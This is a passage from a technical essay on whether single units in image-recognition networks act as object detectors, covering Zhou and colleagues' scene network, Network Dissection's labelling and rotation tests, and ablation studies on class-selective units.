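Across all 20 kinds of object, the median number of filters needed to reach 90 per cent was 40. The counts are probably somewhat too high, because ranking filters by weight may not find the smallest set that works, and the trials went from 50 filters to 80 and then to 100.

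Needing many filters does not by itself rule out grandmother cells, since both Gross and Bowers allow many cells to represent one thing. But if the 40 filters were copies of one another, the best one alone would do about as well as all 40. Performance kept rising as Agrawal and colleagues added filters, so the filters must carry different information about the object, as in a distributed code. This holds to some degree even for people, where a single filter gets halfway to full performance.

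One of Agrawal and colleagues' arguments for a distributed code is weaker. They took the 50 most useful filters for each kind of object and found that any two kinds shared few of them, although related kinds shared more. But a network with a separate group of filters for each kind would also show little sharing. The sizes of the sets are better evidence for a distributed code, because with 20 sets of 50 drawn from only 256 filters, each filter belongs to about four sets on average.

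But in the second fully connected layer, nearer the output, one to three units were enough to reach half of full performance on most kinds of object. After Agrawal and colleagues trained the network further on the 20 PASCAL categories, a single unit reached half of full performance for 18 of them. Two units reached 90 per cent for people and for cars, while sofas still needed 40 units. Units thus came closer to representing single objects when the network had been trained on the categories used in the test.

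Agrawal and colleagues also replaced every activation above zero with 1, so that weak responses counted as much as strong ones, and trained classifiers on the result to recognise the PASCAL objects in whole photographs. Average precision over the 20 kinds of object fell from 65.6 to 60.8 per cent for the last convolutional layer, and only from 74.1 to 73.7 per cent for the second fully connected layer. In this network, which units fire seems to matter more than how strongly they fire. Bowers discounts weak responses in his defence of grandmother cells, but if they were mere noise, giving them the same weight as strong ones should have lowered precision more.

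Agrawal and colleagues tested both how selective a cell is and what an observer can infer from that cell alone. They found cells that roughly fit the description of a grandmother cell for a few objects. *Net2Vec* (2018) took it as established that several filters encode a concept better than one does, and set out to measure how they combine.

### Whether single units are special at all

Agrawal and colleagues assumed that a filter is the right thing to test. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had questioned that assumption some months earlier in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. The paper is best known for showing that tiny changes to a picture can make a network misclassify it, but it opens with a simpler experiment on what single units mean.

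Write φ(x) for the list of activations that a picture x produces in one layer. The usual way to interpret unit i is to find the pictures with the largest ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, where eᵢ is a list with a 1 for unit i and a 0 for every other unit, so that the product is simply the unit's activation. Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a list of random numbers v and looked for the pictures with the largest

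⟨φ(x), v⟩ = v₁φ₁(x) + v₂φ₂(x) + … + vₙφₙ(x)

For example, with three units and v = (0.5, −1, 2), a picture with activations (4, 1, 3) scores 2 − 1 + 6 = 7. A list like v is called a direction because it points somewhere in a space with one axis per unit. A layer with 256 units has 256 axes and infinitely many other directions.

Szegedy and colleagues first compared single units with random directions in activation space using a network that reads handwritten digits. The images that most activated one unit shared a rounded lower stroke, and those for another shared a diagonal stroke. The images for random directions were just as consistent, with one set sharing a loop at the lower left and another a round top. AlexNet gave the same result on photographs it had not seen in training. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in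 individual units.

Later claims to have found "the wheel neuron" usually begin with a row of pictures that excite one unit and all show wheels. If a random mixture of all the units in the layer gives an equally consistent row, then the row is no evidence that the network has dedicated this unit to wheels. The researcher has examined one of many possible directions and named what it responds to. The results of counting a layer's object detectors, switching one off, or tracing how a wheel unit feeds a car unit would then depend on the researcher's choice of axes as much as on the network.

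The evidence for this was thin, however. Szegedy and colleagues judged a few rows of pictures by eye, without independent raters or any count of how often a row made sense. They also looked only at the strongest pictures, a weakness that Agrawal and colleagues criticised a few months later, and they acknowledged that this kind of analysis does not explain how the network behaves on other inputs. Almost any direction would plausibly pass so easy a test, because a trained network gives similar activations to similar pictures, so the few pictures that score highest along any direction are likely to resemble one another. If so, the experiment shows that the test is too weak to tell whether individual units are special, and they may still be.

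Deciding between the two readings requires a measure that covers all the pictures and is applied to both units and random directions. Agrawal and colleagues had such a measure but applied it only to single filters and trained combinations. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) compared units with random directions in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* and found that random directions matched far fewer nameable things. The section on labelling every unit describes the experiment in full.

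Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, suggest why. ReLU acts on each unit separately, setting negative totals to zero, so its effect depends on which quantities the units carry. Suppose two units have totals of 3 and −1 for one picture, and 3 and −2 for another. ReLU turns both pairs into 3 and 0, and the difference between the pictures is lost. If the units carried the sum and difference of those totals instead, they would hold 2 and 4 for the first picture and 1 and 5 for the second, and ReLU would leave both pairs unchanged. Godfrey and colleagues prove that a reversible linear change made before ReLU can be matched by one made after it only if the change reorders the units, multiplies each by a positive number, or does both, which rules out a general rotation of the axes.

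In tests on ResNet-50, a later image classifier that uses ReLU, fewer units matched a nameable thing after a random rotation of the activations. In a version trained without the ReLU at the examined output, rotation made no difference, and in ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no ReLU there, it raised the number. Both of these networks had far fewer matching units before rotation. The 2013 objection therefore seems to hold for some layers and not others, depending on the activation function. AlexNet, VGG-16 and InceptionV1 all use ReLU, which supports the search for wheel neurons in them.

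None of this was known in 2014. Zhou and colleagues, who were then working on scene recognition, took the two papers to suggest that a network trained on ImageNet learns a distributed code for objects. They also noticed that earlier studies of what such networks represent had relied on ImageNet, where the categories are themselves objects, and trained a network on places instead.

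## Object detectors in a network trained to recognise scenes, 2014

Zhou and colleagues studied a network trained on scenes because it is easier to say what a scene consists of than what an object consists of. People have names for parts of a face, such as the eyes and nose, but a network that recognises faces may rely on other pieces that have no name, and different sets of pieces may work equally well, so researchers can't know in advance which parts to look for. A bedroom contains objects that people can name, such as a bed, a lamp and a side table, and a lamp can also appear in a living room. If a network that sorts scenes develops units for these objects, people should be able to recognise what the units respond to.

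Zhou and colleagues used two networks with AlexNet's design. The object network, trained on ImageNet, correctly classified 57.4 per cent of test pictures into 1,000 categories. The scene network, trained on Places, correctly classified 50.0 per cent of test pictures into 205 scene types. The object network reached 40.8 per cent on the same scene test when Zhou and colleagues kept its learned features and trained only a new linear classifier on top of them.

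The scene network had no object labels to learn from. *Places* describes how Zhou and colleagues searched the web for each scene name combined with adjectives such as "messy" or "sunny", and paid people to check whether each picture showed that kind of place. However, some of the scene categories, such as mountains and swimming pools, also name things, so a mountain unit is less surprising than a lamp unit.

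Zhou and colleagues compared the two networks by running about 200,000 pictures through both, roughly half of objects (from ImageNet) and half of scenes, and finding the 100 that most strongly activated each layer as a whole. In the second pooling layer, 55 of the object network's top 100 pictures showed objects, compared with 47 of the scene network's. In the second fully connected layer, the counts were 78 and 24. The early layers of both networks thus responded most to a similar mix of pictures, while the later layers responded most to the kind of picture their network was trained on.

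### Erasing a bedroom piece by piece

Zhou and colleagues first tested which parts of a picture the network needs to recognise a scene. They divided a correctly classified picture into segments and took out the segment whose removal least reduced the score for the correct scene. They repeated this until the network got the scene wrong. The segments left just before that point are roughly the minimum the network needs to recognise the scene.

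Suppose a bedroom picture scores 0.80, and the score would fall to 0.78 without the lamp, 0.75 without the window, 0.70 without the wall and 0.30 without the bed. The procedure removes the lamp, then tests the remaining segments again. It keeps the bed as long as removing another segment would lower the score less.

In one version of the experiment, a program divided the pictures into segments. In the other, Zhou and colleagues used the SUN database, a collection of scene photographs in which people had outlined and named the objects, which let them count the objects that remained after segments were removed.

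| Scene | What survived, and in what share of pictures |
| --- | --- |
| Bedroom | Bed 87%, wall 28%, window 21% |
| Art gallery | Paintings 81%, pictures 58% |
| Amusement park | Carousel 75%, ride 64%, roller coaster 50% |
| Bookstore | Bookcase 96%, books 68%, shelves 67% |

The network's answer seems to depend on the bed in particular. Beds are large, and erasing a large segment changes more of the picture, which might explain why they survive, but walls are usually large too and survived in only 28 per cent of bedrooms. This experiment concerns only the network's final answer, which could depend on beds even if the network spread its information about them over hundreds of units.

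### Finding what a unit responds to within a picture

To connect objects to single units, Zhou and colleagues had to know which part of a picture excites a unit. They adapted a method from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), which involves sliding a grey square over a photograph and recording how the network's responses change. In one of that paper's examples, covering a dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian". When the square hid the face but not a ball, the network's answer became "tennis ball".

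Zhou and colleagues used an 11-by-11 patch of random pixels instead of the grey square. For each unit, they took the pictures that activated it most and made about 5,000 copies of each, moving the patch three pixels between copies. They then compared the unit's activation on each copy with its activation on the original. If a lamp picture gives an activation of 50, a patch over the lampshade might lower it to 20 and a patch over the wall to 49. Plotting these differences gives a map of the picture with high values where the unit's response depends on the pixels. They centred each map on the spot that had activated the unit most, then averaged the maps.

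The result is the unit's actual receptive field, which they compared with the field calculated from the network's design. Each size below is the side length of a square, in pixels.

| Layer | In theory | Scene network | Object network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First pooling layer | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| Second pooling layer | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| Third convolutional layer | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| Fourth convolutional layer | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
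| Last pooling layer (pool5) | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

The gap between the actual and theoretical receptive fields widens with depth. In pool5, the last layer before the fully connected ones, the actual field covers only about a seventh of its theoretical area. Sizes in that layer vary a lot between units, with a standard deviation of about 20 pixels. Field sizes hardly differ between the two networks, so the training pictures seem to have little effect on them.

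These measurements help distinguish units that respond to an object from units that respond to the scene around it. Lamps mostly appear in rooms, so a unit that responds to pictures with lamps might be responding to the room. But a receptive field of 72 pixels rarely covers a whole room, which makes that explanation less likely.

### Naming the units

Zhou and colleagues then used each unit's field to cut out the regions that excited it, and showed the 60 that excited it most to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The workers described in their own words what the 60 cut-outs had in common, and marked any that didn't fit. They also classified what they had named as one of six types: simple elements and colours, textures and materials, regions and surfaces such as road or grass, object parts, objects, or scenes. Each set also contained three pictures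 with strongly negative scores for the unit, and workers could submit their answers only if they marked these as not fitting.

A unit's precision is the share of its cut-outs that fit the name a worker gave it. If 50 of the 60 cut-outs fit, the precision is 83 per cent. In the scene network's pool5 layer, precision was 96 per cent for a unit named "legs", 93 per cent for "ocean", 84 per cent for "lamps", 70 per cent for "pool table", 60 per cent for "dinner table" and 54 per cent for "shrubs".

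Zhou and colleagues compared the types of unit across layers, counting only units with a precision above 75 per cent, which was about 60 per cent of the units in each layer. They give no reason for choosing that threshold. The early layers of both networks had more units for simple elements and colours, and the later layers had more for objects and scenes. The scene network had more units for objects than the object network did, while the object network had more for parts of objects, especially around the fourth convolutional layer. This may be partly because an ImageNet picture often shows one large object, so a window of 60 or 70 pixels may take in only a dog's leg, while a lamp in a picture of a bedroom fits inside it.

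### Which objects the units respond to

In the scene network's pool5 layer, 15 of the 256 units responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps. Many objects, including beds, cars, wardrobes and windmills, had only one unit each. In the object network's pool5 layer, 15 units responded to dogs and several more to parts of dogs.

Zhou and colleagues counted 115 units in the scene network's pool5 that did not detect objects, which leaves 141 that did. *Understand and Leverage the Internal Representations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, a later set of slides by Zhou, gives 151, against 59 for the object network. By either count, the scene network has more than twice as many. These counts use the word "object" loosely. The scene network's list includes grass, sky and water, which are regions or surfaces in the workers' scheme, and the object network's list includes heads and legs. Counting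 only things like lamps and cars would give lower numbers for both networks.

The network may have developed units for these objects and not others because these are the most common. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 8,220 SUN pictures of the same 205 kinds of place by comparing how often each object appears with how many pool5 units respond to it. The correlation was 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

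The other possibility is that the objects help to tell scenes apart. Zhou and colleagues used the human outlines in SUN to measure how well each object identifies each kind of scene, then counted the scenes for which each object was the most informative. This count had a correlation of 0.84 with the number of units detecting the object. Squaring the correlation shows that usefulness accounts for about 71 per cent of the variation in the number of units. The same calculation gives about 29 per cent for frequency. Walls are the most common object in SUN, but they appear in nearly every kind of room and so do little to distinguish one from another. More units detected buildings than any other object.

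This is good evidence that object detectors arise because they help with the task. The dog units in the object network also support this, since a network that must tell breeds apart needs to represent dogs in detail. The evidence is not conclusive, because an object has to appear fairly often to be useful, so frequency and usefulness overlap. Usefulness was also measured using outlines drawn by people, which does not test whether the network's answers depend on the units.

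Strong activation alone doesn't show that a unit matters to the network's answer. In a picture of a car from Zeiler and Fergus, the strongest map in the top convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the network's answer depended most on the wheel. To find out whether the lamp units help the network recognise bedrooms, a researcher would have to switch them off, as later studies did with other units.

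The other 115 units did not detect objects. Zhou and colleagues suggested that this may be due to incomplete training, or that these units may represent scenes by texture or by parts, alongside the units that detect objects.

### Six units for lamps

The six lamp units each respond to a particular kind of lamp, and the nine people units respond to people at different sizes or doing different things. Gross and Lettvin allowed for many grandmother cells per grandmother, but those cells would be interchangeable copies. These units are not interchangeable, so a researcher would have to check all six lamp units to find out whether a picture contains a lamp of any kind.

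Whether a unit stands for one thing depends on how narrowly the things are defined. Someone could still argue that each unit does, with perhaps one for desk lamps and another for ceiling lamps. The worker who examined unit 13 called it "lamps", but its name became "desk lamp" when Zhou and colleagues matched the workers' names to the SUN categories, although the sixty cut-outs were the same. Plaut and McClelland had made a similar complaint about toast, since any claim that a cell stands for one thing depends on somebody's list of things.

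Their other point, that a code is localist or distributed only relative to such a list, also applies here. Zhou and colleagues describe objects as a distributed code for scenes, because the same objects occur in many scenes. Even if pool5 had a perfect unit for lamps, the network would represent a bedroom by the joint activity of its units for beds, lamps and windows, and no single pool5 unit would stand for bedrooms.

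### Beyond the sixty strongest pictures

The 60 pictures used to name a unit are about 0.03 per cent of a collection of 200,000. Suppose that 10,000 of the pictures contain a lamp, and that 50 of a unit's top 60 do. The unit passes the 75 per cent cut, but the test doesn't show how strongly the unit responds to the other 9,950 pictures of lamps. It also doesn't show what else excites the unit slightly less than the top 60 do. Gale and colleagues later based much of their case against calling such units object detectors on this missing information.

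The measure also can't detect a name that is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of six pictures, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit that responds only to the dogs and the cat. Workers who saw the pictures that excite the unit would agree that "pet" and "animal" both fit all three, so both names would score 100 per cent. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of pictures that both fit the name and excite the unit by the number that do at least one of these. It gives "pet" 1 and "animal" only 0.5, because the bear, the monkey and the flamingo are animals that don't excite the unit.

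A unit's weak activations can have a different meaning from its strong ones. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided each unit's activations into ranges from weak to strong, searched for the best description of each range, and found that the descriptions differed. The researchers also found signs that networks use several of these ranges to make decisions, so the weak activations may be more than noise.

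It is hard to measure how well a name fits a unit over its whole range, because someone has to check thousands of ordinary pictures. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimated this fit from 90 carefully chosen pictures per unit. They tested five automatic naming methods on 100 random units in each of two ImageNet classifiers, both newer than AlexNet. The best method's names had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the units' activations. Careless answers from crowd workers explain some of the low correlation, since the workers were wrong about 13 per cent of the time even for clear concepts such as lizards. The units also came from networks trained on objects, so the result is only weak evidence of how well "lamp" fits a unit in the 2014 scene network. Still, it suggests that a name can fit the pictures that activate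 a unit most strongly and describe the unit's overall behaviour poorly.

Zhou and colleagues ran one test that went beyond the top 60. They used the named pool5 units to find objects in the SUN pictures, and scored the results by average precision, the measure that Agrawal and colleagues had used, and by IoU. Here IoU is the area of overlap between the region the unit marks and the object's outline, divided by the total area the two cover. They give both scores, in per cent, for eight objects.

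| Object | Average precision | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bed | 81.1 | 24.6 |
| Mountain | 47.6 | 11.3 |
| Building | 47.2 | 14.6 |
| Billiard table | 42.6 | 3.2 |
| Sofa | 36.2 | 10.8 |
| Washing machine | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Fireplace | 22.9 | 5.3 |
| Wardrobe | 12.7 | 4.2 |

Zhou and colleagues considered the performance of many units very high, and took it as strong evidence that the units detect the objects. That seems fair for beds. A wardrobe unit with an average precision of 12.7 per cent is a poor detector by ordinary standards, although a unit that responded at random would do much worse, because wardrobes are rare in the pictures. The IoU figures are low partly because a unit usually marks only part of an object. For example, a unit that marked exactly one quarter of every bed and nothing else would score 25 per cent.

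Zhou and colleagues showed the workers only the pictures for single units, so the precision scores can't be used to tell whether the network's own units are easier to name than random mixtures of units. Szegedy and colleagues had reported a year earlier that such mixtures give rows of pictures as consistent as those of single units. Testing mixtures would have meant more work by hand, and naming one layer of 256 units already required people to look at more than 15,000 cut-outs. Zhou called the method "not scalable" in his slides, and for the next study his group replaced the workers with a collection of pictures whose contents people had already labelled pixel by pixel.

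## Labelling every unit and switching units off, 2017 to 2020

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced Broden, a "broadly and densely labeled" collection of images, and a program that uses it to name every unit in a network without anyone looking at the pictures that excite the units. They also tested whether random mixtures of units would get as many names as the individual units. Other researchers switched units off to see whether networks rely on them, and their first results seemed to contradict each other.

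### How a unit gets its name

Broden combines five older collections and covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials, textures, scenes and colours. Objects, parts and materials are outlined in the pictures, so the program can look up what each pixel shows, while scenes and textures have one label for the whole picture. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the front leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

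The program runs every Broden picture x through the network and does the following for each unit k.

1. It records the unit's activation map for every picture.
2. It finds the threshold Tₖ that only 0.5 per cent of the unit's activations exceed, counting all positions in all pictures. Each unit has its own threshold, because some units give larger numbers than others.
3. It enlarges each map to the size of the labelled picture and fills in the pixels between map positions with weighted averages of their neighbours.
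4. It keeps the pixels where the enlarged map reaches Tₖ. These pixels are the unit's mask, Mₖ(x).
5. It compares the masks with L(x), the pixels labelled with a concept c, and adds up the results over the whole dataset:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L(x)|

The score is again the overlap divided by the total area that the two cover, with both summed only over pictures that have labels of the concept's kind. A unit counts as a detector for the concept if its score is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit gets the name of the highest-scoring one.

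Suppose that in a very small dataset, a unit's masks cover 300 pixels, cars cover 900, and the two overlap in 100. Together they cover 300 + 900 − 100 = 1,100 pixels, so the score is 100/1,100, or about 0.09. This is well above the threshold, so the unit counts as a car detector, although it marks only a ninth of the car pixels and two thirds of its mask area lies on other things. With areas of these sizes, an overlap of 47 pixels would be enough to meet the threshold.

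The cutoff of 0.04 is still well above chance. If cars covered 1 per cent of all pixels and a unit's mask fell at random, the score would be about 0.003. A passing score therefore shows that a unit prefers cars to most other things, which is much less than people usually mean by "detector". For this reason, Gale and colleagues later re-tested some of the units that the program had named "bus". Bau and colleagues chose the cutoff themselves, and report that other cutoffs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

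### Units that the program misses

A unit with a clear meaning can still score low, because each mask covers about 0.5 per cent of the pixels, whatever the unit responds to. If a colour covered 20 per cent of all pixels, a unit that marked only that colour would score at most 0.5/20 = 0.025 and fail. The program also can't label anything missing from Broden, as Bau and colleagues point out.

In the longer paper on the method, Zhou and colleagues used human raters to check the program's names for units in AlexNet trained on Places. They first counted the units for which raters accepted a name that other people had written, then asked raters whether the program's names fitted the same units.

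| Layer | Units | Units with an accepted human name | Of these, colours and textures | Of these, objects | Program's names that raters accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 55 | 2 | 37% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 98 | 22 | 56% |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 108 | 109 | 54% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 91 | 127 | 59% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 35 | 114 | 71% |

In the fifth layer, raters rejected the program's names for about 56 of the 194 units that people could name. Some of the disagreements are near misses, such as a fourth-layer unit that people called "windows" and the program called "chequered". Human names aren't a perfect standard either, since a second group of raters accepted only 91 per cent of them in the fifth layer. But the 20-point gap between the acceptance rates for human and program names suggests that the program gives some clear units the wrong name.

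Gaps in the labels still affect current work. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, use Network Dissection to name the directions they find in a network. They call it a best-effort approach, because these gaps may count against directions found without using labels.

### Which networks have the most detectors

The table shows the same pattern that researchers found by hand in the 2014 study. Colours and textures dominate the early layers, and objects make up more than half of the named units in the last layer. Zhou, Bau and Torralba's *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* reports the following counts from the program for the last convolutional layer.

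| Network | Training pictures | Object detectors | Different objects detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet | Places | 774 | 84 |

The last layer of this ResNet has 2,048 units, eight times as many as AlexNet's, which explains part of the difference between the two designs. Both networks develop detectors for more kinds of object when trained on places. ResNet has more detectors in total when trained on ImageNet, but many of them duplicate each other. Dogs have the most detectors, as in the 2014 study.

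AlexNet trained on places has 81 object detectors by this count, 114 by the names people gave units in the longer paper, and 141 or 151 in the 2014 study. The networks had the same design and the same kind of training, so the number of object detectors depends heavily on who or what counts them. It is safer to compare networks under one method than to rely on any single total.

With that method, ResNet has the largest number of different detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Deeper networks generally have more. Bau and colleagues also tripled the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 units to 768 and removed its fully connected layers. Accuracy hardly changed, but the layer had many more detectors. Widening it further, to 2,048 units, added few new concepts.

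The training task also affects which detectors a network develops. Bau and colleagues tested networks trained without human labels on tasks such as colouring black-and-white photographs, solving jigsaw puzzles made from a picture, or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors. The colouring network had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input never contains colour. Zhou and colleagues found in the longer paper that a network trained to write captions did develop many object detectors.

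In AlexNet, object detectors began to emerge after about 10,000 of the 300,000 training steps, or roughly one pass through the 2.4 million training pictures. During training, one unit responded to roads before it responded to cars. Three training runs from different random weights ended with similar numbers of detectors. Batch normalisation, a technique that rescales activations during training, raised accuracy slightly, from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent, but greatly reduced the number of detectors, so a better classifier doesn't necessarily have more of them.

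### Rotating the units of a layer

Szegedy and colleagues had found that the pictures that most excite a random mixture of units look as consistent as those that most excite a single unit. Bau and colleagues repeated the comparison with their score, which uses all the pictures, including those that excite a unit only moderately.

"Network Dissection" (Bau et al., 2017) replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them by rotating the axes of the activation space. Suppose there are only two units, one that responds to lamps with activation a and one that responds to beds with activation b. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new units with activations (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2. A picture of a lamp that gave (4, 0) now gives (2.8, 2.8), and a picture of a bed that gave (0, 4) now gives (−2.8, 2.8). The second new unit has the same activation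 for both pictures, so it doesn't distinguish lamps from beds. The two new units together still do, and rotating back recovers the original activations exactly.

The rotation is reversible, so it loses no information. If f(x) is the layer's output, Q the rotation and g the rest of the network, then computing g(Qᵀr) from the rotated activations r = Qf(x) gives the same answer as the original network for every picture. Yet the rotation reduced the number of different concepts with a detector by 80 per cent, and the reduction was smaller for smaller rotations.

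In the longer paper, Zhou and colleagues also checked whether a network can learn from rotated activations. They froze AlexNet up to its last pooling layer and retrained the three layers above it, once on the original activations and once on rotated ones. Accuracy rose from 50.3 per cent to 51.9 per cent with the original activations and to 51.7 per cent with the rotated ones.

Szegedy and colleagues were right that the information belongs to the layer as a whole, since the rotated layer is just as useful. But contrary to their other claim, single units are easier to interpret than random mixtures, at least in this network. The longer paper shows why their test missed the difference. For heads, the pictures that most strongly activated one of the mixtures looked very consistent, but the mixture's IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit.

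The experiment does not settle whether units are the best directions to study, because it compares them only with random mixtures of units. A mixture chosen to represent a concept could still match that concept better than any single unit does. The experiment also does not show that the network uses its lamp unit to recognise bedrooms.

### Class-selective units and average accuracy

The usual way to test whether a network uses a unit is ablation, which means setting the unit's activation to zero and measuring how much worse the network performs. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) ablated units in three networks: one for handwritten digits, one for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a ResNet for ImageNet.

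For each unit they also calculated a class-selectivity index. They averaged the unit's activation over the test pictures of each class, and took the highest class average, μ_max, and the mean over all other classes, μ_−max:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max)

A unit that averages 6 on the class it responds to most and 2 on the others scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. The score ranges from 0, for a unit that responds equally to all classes, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one.

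Morcos and colleagues found that removing the most selective units did not do the most harm. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm. This negative correlation came mainly from the early layers, and selectivity and harm were unrelated in the later layers. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that studying them could mislead researchers about how networks work.

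However, the index measures something different from Network Dissection. Morcos and colleagues note that they tested selectivity for classes, and that the results may not extend to features such as lamps. When there are many classes, the index also barely separates units that respond to one class from units that respond to several. In a network with 365 scene classes, a unit that averages 6 on ten kinds of bedroom and hotel room and 0 on everything else would score 0.95, almost the same as a unit that responds only to bedrooms.

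Morcos and colleagues measured the harm from switching units off only as an average over the whole test set. A bed unit's effect on that average depends on how many of the classes contain beds.

### Looking at one class at a time

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed units one by one from AlexNet and a smaller ResNet and recorded the accuracy for each class. Removing a unit in AlexNet's fifth layer that responded to beds lowered the network's overall accuracy on 365 kinds of place only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15.

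These numbers are compatible because every class has the same number of test pictures, so the drop in overall accuracy is the average of the drops for each class. An average drop of 0.2 points over 365 classes adds up to about 73 points, and youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of them. Some classes also do slightly better after a removal, which offsets some of the losses in the average. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

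For more than half of the units in the fifth layer, removal lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points, while overall accuracy always fell by less than 1 point. Zhou and colleagues confirmed the result of Morcos and colleagues that class-selective units matter less to overall accuracy. But they also found that the more selective a unit was, the more its removal hurt the class it affected most. A unit that helps with only a few classes has a large effect on those classes and a small effect on the average. Morcos and colleagues reported the effect on the average, and Zhou and colleagues added the effect on individual classes.

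The largest fall in accuracy among 365 classes tends to overstate a unit's importance, since the network will get a few more pictures wrong in some class by chance whichever unit is removed. Zhou and colleagues partly dealt with this by removing random directions from the layer, which caused smaller falls on the same measure than removing real units. They also trained a simple classifier on the units of three copies of AlexNet to predict which class a unit mattered to most from how well it matched each Broden concept. It picked the right class out of 365 for 39 per cent of the units in two other copies, so a unit's label gives some indication of what the network uses the unit for.

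*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports similar results from separate experiments, and also found that some units mattered to most classes, others to specific classes, and some to none.

### Twenty units for a ski resort

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, extended the test from single units to groups, using VGG-16 trained on Places365. They replaced the human-labelled pictures with a program that labels pixels automatically, so they could test the network on scene pictures like those it was trained on. The program covers 1,825 concepts. They also changed the threshold for a unit's mask to the top 1 per cent of its activations. The program's object labels had a mean IoU of only 23.4 per cent against human labels, so its errors may explain some of the units' low scores.

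The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Unit 150 responded to aeroplanes, although the training labels included airfields and runways but not aeroplanes. Its IoU was only 0.09. Bau and colleagues tested whether a cut-off on its activation could separate ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from the other 998 in new pictures. It reached 85.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This figure gives equal weight to aeroplanes and everything else, so most of the unit's detections would be false where aeroplanes are rare, as with the face neuron of 2012.

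For each scene class, Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on that class in the training pictures. They then removed groups of units and measured accuracy on other pictures, so that chance drops in accuracy during the ranking couldn't inflate the result. The four most important units for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The score below is again balanced, and measures how well the network tells ski resorts from all other scenes.

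| Units removed | Ski resorts against the rest | All 365 classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

Without 20 of the layer's units, the network can barely recognise ski resorts but classifies other scenes nearly as well as before. With only those 20 units, it can still tell ski resorts from other scenes but can hardly tell the other scenes apart. Across all classes, removing the top 20 units for a class lowered the score for that class to 53.0 per cent on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

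These units affect the result, unlike the light on Thomas and French's food machine, and this is the strongest evidence so far that object detectors are part of how a network recognises scenes. But Bau and colleagues chose the units by their effect on the class and looked at their names afterwards. The experiment therefore shows that a few units matter a great deal to each class. It is less clear how much of their effect comes from the objects they are named after, though Bau and colleagues did find that the units that matter to the most classes also match nameable concepts best.

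The network represents a ski resort by a combination of units, as the 2014 study had proposed for bedrooms, so the result doesn't make any of them a grandmother cell for ski resorts. With 365 classes, 20 important units per class and 512 units in total, each unit is on average among the top 20 for about 14 classes. Snow units presumably help with several classes.

As a further check, Bau and colleagues altered a picture of a ski resort, in ways invisible to the eye, until VGG-16 classified it as a bedroom. The units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, and the units for beds, heads and sofas responded in places where none of these things were. Across 1,000 such pictures, the units that changed most were those the ablations had identified as most important to the old and new classes.

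### Trees and doors in an image generator

Bau and colleagues also studied networks that make pictures, a line of work that *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) had introduced. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, learns without labels to turn random numbers into pictures that look like its training pictures. Unlike a classifier's lamp unit, which responds to lamps already in the picture, a unit in a picture-making network activates before the object exists. To name the units in the generator, the part of the GAN that makes the pictures, the researchers compared each unit's activation map with the objects in the resulting picture.

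In a generator trained on photographs of kitchens, 19 units in the fifth layer matched objects and 41 matched parts of objects. Unlike the classifier, the generator had the most nameable units in its middle layers, and more for parts than for whole objects.

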